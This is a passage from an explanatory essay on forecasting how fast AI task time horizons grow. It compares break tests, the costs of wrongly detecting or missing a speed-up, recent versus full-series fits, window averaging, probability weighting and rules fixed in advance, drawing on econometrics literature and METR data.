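Their statistic is the squared gap between the two estimates divided by the difference between their variances. For the slopes of the invented series it is about 31, far above 7.00. With the same slopes but a scatter of half a doubling, it would be only 2.7. The recent fit would still be more accurate, with a typical error of 0.16 against 0.25, but the analyst could not prove this from the ten readings.

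In a large collection of US economic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks worth modelling were two to three times rarer than the standard test indicates. According to *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of their paper, modelling a break early in the data helps only if the break is about three times as large as the noise, and even a late break has to be larger than the noise.

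### What each mistake costs

A time horizon has to double 7.4 times to grow from one hour to 167 hours, a working month. This takes about 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 30 if it doubles every four. A forecaster who wrongly reports a break from the slower rate to the faster one therefore expects AI to complete month-long tasks about 22 months too early, and one who misses a real break expects it about 22 months too late.

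The two mistakes lead to errors in opposite directions. After 30 months, the forecaster who assumed a false break expects a horizon of 167 hours, but the actual horizon is about 20 hours. After 52 months, the forecaster who missed a real break also expects 167 hours, but the actual horizon is about 8,000 hours, or four working years.

The gap in dates is smaller when the forecast starts from a more recent model. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, and 167 hours is 3.4 doublings beyond 16. The fast trend reaches 167 hours after 14 months and the slow one after 24, a gap of about ten months.

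A missed break does the most harm when preparation takes a long time. Suppose a government needs two years to secure its networks against AI agents that can carry out month-long attacks, and the horizon is now one hour. On the fast trend it must begin within six months, but on the slow trend it can wait 28. If it wrongly relies on the slow trend, its networks will be exposed for 22 months, whereas if it wrongly relies on the fast one, it will finish 22 months early and pay for upkeep it did not yet need. AISI's security advice and Anthropic's safety threshold both concern such situations.

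For others, wrongly detecting a break is the worse mistake. An employer who stops training junior staff because AI will soon do their work can't quickly replace the experience those recruits would have gained. A company that signs long contracts for data centres on the basis of a four-month doubling time has to pay for them even if demand grows at the old pace. A funder of safety research might cancel a five-year project that would have finished in time. False warnings also make people less likely to believe the next one.

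A person's costs determine how much evidence they should require. If *p* is the probability that the pace has changed, acting on the new pace has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where the two *C*s are the costs of acting on a false break and of missing a real one. If a missed break costs four times as much, the forecaster should act once *p* passes 20%. If a false break costs four times as much, the threshold is 80%. Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, describe a method that gives a probability for each possible break and reports those above a chosen cutoff, which a forecaster could set with this formula.

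Epoch AI's fit to its capabilities index put the probability of a kink at about 85%, assuming a kink and an unbroken line were equally likely beforehand. At that probability, people should keep planning on the old pace only if planning for a false kink would do them more than 5.7 times as much harm as missing a real one. The usual 5% significance test does not take the relative harm of these two errors into account.

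### The case for fitting recent models

Several organisations now describe METR's time horizons as doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project use 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons. The table shows how long time horizons would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 under each estimate.

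| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 6.5 | 22 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 | 15 |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 | 14 to 15 |
| AISI, from METR's data | 4.2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | About 4 | 14 |
| METR, models since 2024 | 2.9 | 10 |

The estimates near four months all come from METR's tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Other tests give better support, since AISI's cyber horizons and Epoch AI's index, converted to doublings, have grown at a similar pace. The four-month pace also forecast METR's 2025 and early 2026 measurements much better than the seven-month pace did.

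The change is also large compared with the noise. At a seven-month doubling time the horizon gains 0.86 doublings per half-year, and at four months it gains 1.5. If each half-yearly step has a random error of half a doubling, the difference is 1.3 times the error. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, using only recent data with an estimated break date started to work better than using the whole series when this ratio reached 1. Their series had 100 observations, so this is only a rough guide for a series with a few dozen models.

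The speed-up probably came from the move to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which further strengthens the case for fitting only the recent data, because developers trained the older models differently. A forecaster who fits the whole series assumes that the growth rate under the old methods still helps predict growth under the new ones, and nobody has given a strong reason to think so.

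### The case for the long baseline

The recent segment is short, and its slope depends on choices that analysts made after seeing the data. In METR's series, moving the start date from 2023 to 2024 shortens the estimated doubling time by a third. The trend fitted to the whole series is more stable and hardly changed when METR enlarged its task suite.

A recent window can also contain too narrow a range of conditions. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, warn that models fitted to short, calm periods understated the risks before the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank of England estimated its inflation models on about 30 years of low inflation, leaving out the 1970s and 1980s. In February 2022 it forecast 5.5% inflation for early 2023, but the actual figure was 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors, so the choice of data was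 not the only cause. Pesaran and Smith still kept the high-inflation years in their own forecasts. Similarly, an AI trend fitted to data from 2024 onward includes almost none of the slow stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its error bars don't allow for another one.

The cause of the speed-up may also limit how long it lasts. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total compute grows 5x a year. If it raises the share to 50% over two years, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35x a year. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total, apart from one more doubling if the share rises to 100%. If the recent gains came from this rapid growth, they should slow when it ends. The 3.4-month doubling of training compute that OpenAI reported ended in a similar way, after developers had used up the easy increases.

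This argument is weakest on timing. Developers do not publish the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is. Better training methods could also keep gains going after the share stops rising. The slowdown some forecasters expected in 2026 or 2027 had not appeared in Epoch AI's index by September 2026.

A slowdown affects long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, doubles every four months for one more year, and then returns to doubling every seven months. It reaches a working month (167 hours) after about 15 months, only one month later than if the fast pace had continued. It reaches a working year (about 2,000 hours) after 40 months, compared with 28 months if the fast pace had continued and 49 if the slow pace had applied from the start. The recent fit is therefore the better choice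 for forecasts of a year or so, and the long baseline becomes more relevant for forecasts of several years.

Even a forecaster who expects the old slope to return should project it from the current level. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years, it gains 3.4 more doublings than it would at the old pace, so it would stay more than ten times above the old trend line after the slope returned to normal.

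### Averaging over windows and weighting recent data

A forecaster who can't decide where to start the data can fit lines from several starting points and average their slopes. For the invented series, this gives eight lines, the shortest fitted to the last three readings and the longest to all ten. Their average slope is 1.35, which means a doubling time of 4.4 months, between the 5.0 months from the full fit and the 4.2 from the recent one.

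The average does well in this example because it doesn't depend on a break date. If the scatter is half a doubling, its typical error is 0.14, compared with 0.16 for the fit to the last five readings, even though that fit uses the correct date, and 0.25 for the fit to all ten. At a scatter of 0.15, the average has an error of 0.09, worse than the 0.05 of the recent fit but much better than the 0.24 of the full one. If there was no break and the scatter is half a doubling, the error is 0.11 for the average, 0.16 for the recent fit and 0.06 for the full one. The average is rarely the best choice, but it avoids the largest errors of the other two.

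Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations give similar but less consistent results. The table shows forecast errors for a series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th, relative to a forecast that ignores the break. Values below 1 mean a smaller error than that forecast's.

| Simulated series | Data after the estimated break | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small break in a coefficient | 0.86 | 0.79 |
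| Large break in the same coefficient | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Averaging performed better when the break was small, because the analyst then had difficulty dating it, and worse when the break was large and easy to find. Both methods did little harm when there was no break.

Gains on real data have been modest. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock index futures. Averaging over windows gave about 3% less error than fitting only the data after the last detected break, but using all the data did almost as well. Stock returns are close to unpredictable, so they are a poor guide to series with strong trends. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting methods on 60 economic series, most of which had breaks that mattered for forecasts, and found no method was consistently best.

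Another compromise is to give recent readings more weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) derives the best weights for two kinds of change. If the trend shifts slightly all the time, each reading should get a constant fraction of the next one's weight. If the trend changed once, all readings before the break should get one weight and all those after it another. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) also gives each segment its own weight, which reduced forecast errors in the paper's simulations.

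The weights are hard to choose because the best ones depend on the size of the break. Economists often reduce the weight by 1% to 5% with each older observation, but in a series of ten readings even a 5% reduction leaves the oldest with 63% of the weight of the newest. With a 20% reduction, the invented series has a doubling time of 4.7 months. Pesaran and Smith conclude that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window or the weights, and that the size of a recent break is especially hard to estimate.

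### Stating a probability for each trend

Averaging can hide an important disagreement. Suppose a forecaster thinks doubling times of four and seven months are equally likely. The average is 5.5 months, at which task length would take about 41 months to grow from one hour to 167 hours, which matches neither trend. Reporting a 50% chance of about 30 months and a 50% chance of about 52 is more informative. The government in the earlier example could then weigh the downsides of starting early against an even chance of starting too late.

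The probabilities should change as new models arrive. If the first measurement and each later one have errors of half a doubling, a model released six months later that falls exactly on the four-month line raises the probability of the fast trend from 50% to only 60%. A model on that line after a year raises it to 84%. The two lines are still close together before then, so most of the useful evidence comes after about a year.

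A forecaster can also give some probability to trends other than these two, such as a further speed-up or a return to the old pace after a year. But the starting probabilities are a matter of judgement. Someone who begins by giving the old trend 90% would, on the same evidence, give the fast trend only 37% after a year. Stating the starting probabilities lets readers see how much of a forecast comes from the data and how much from prior beliefs.

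### A rule fixed in advance

Analysts can avoid some of the problems with break tests by deciding beforehand what would count as a break. As the temperature record showed, a much smaller change can pass the test if its date was fixed in advance.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a rule of this type. In one example, the forecaster chooses between a long window of 500 observations and a short one of 250, and the only break lies halfway through the long window. The forecaster keeps the long window unless the short one's advantage exceeds a threshold, so random variation alone will rarely be enough to remove the old data from the forecast.

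A similar rule for time horizons could start from a written forecast. Suppose an analyst expects the horizon to double every seven months, assumes that measurements scatter by half a doubling, and measures one leading model every six months. To keep the chance of a false break at 5%, the analyst could report a break if the first new model is more than 0.82 doublings above the forecast, or wait for a second model and report a break if the two average more than 0.58 doublings above it. If the doubling time has fallen to four months, the analyst would detect the change 36% of the time with the first option, after six months, and 86% of the time with the second, after a year.

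These figures are optimistic because they assume that the forecast line is exactly right and the errors are independent. A one-time jump could also trigger the rule, so the forecaster would need to fit other models before concluding that the slope had changed. But before seeing any results, the forecaster would know the chance of a false break and the likely delay in detecting a real one.

Such a rule works only if it covers every choice that could change the answer. Anthropic's policy sets a ratio of 2 for the pace of progress, but METR's estimate came close to 2 with one baseline and fell well short of it with another. For METR's own series, a rule would have to specify the success rate, the start date, which models count as frontier models, how to treat a horizon beyond the longest tasks, and what to do when METR changes its tasks. When the tasks change, the simplest approach is to measure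 several older models on the new tasks and recalculate the forecast before looking at any new model's score.
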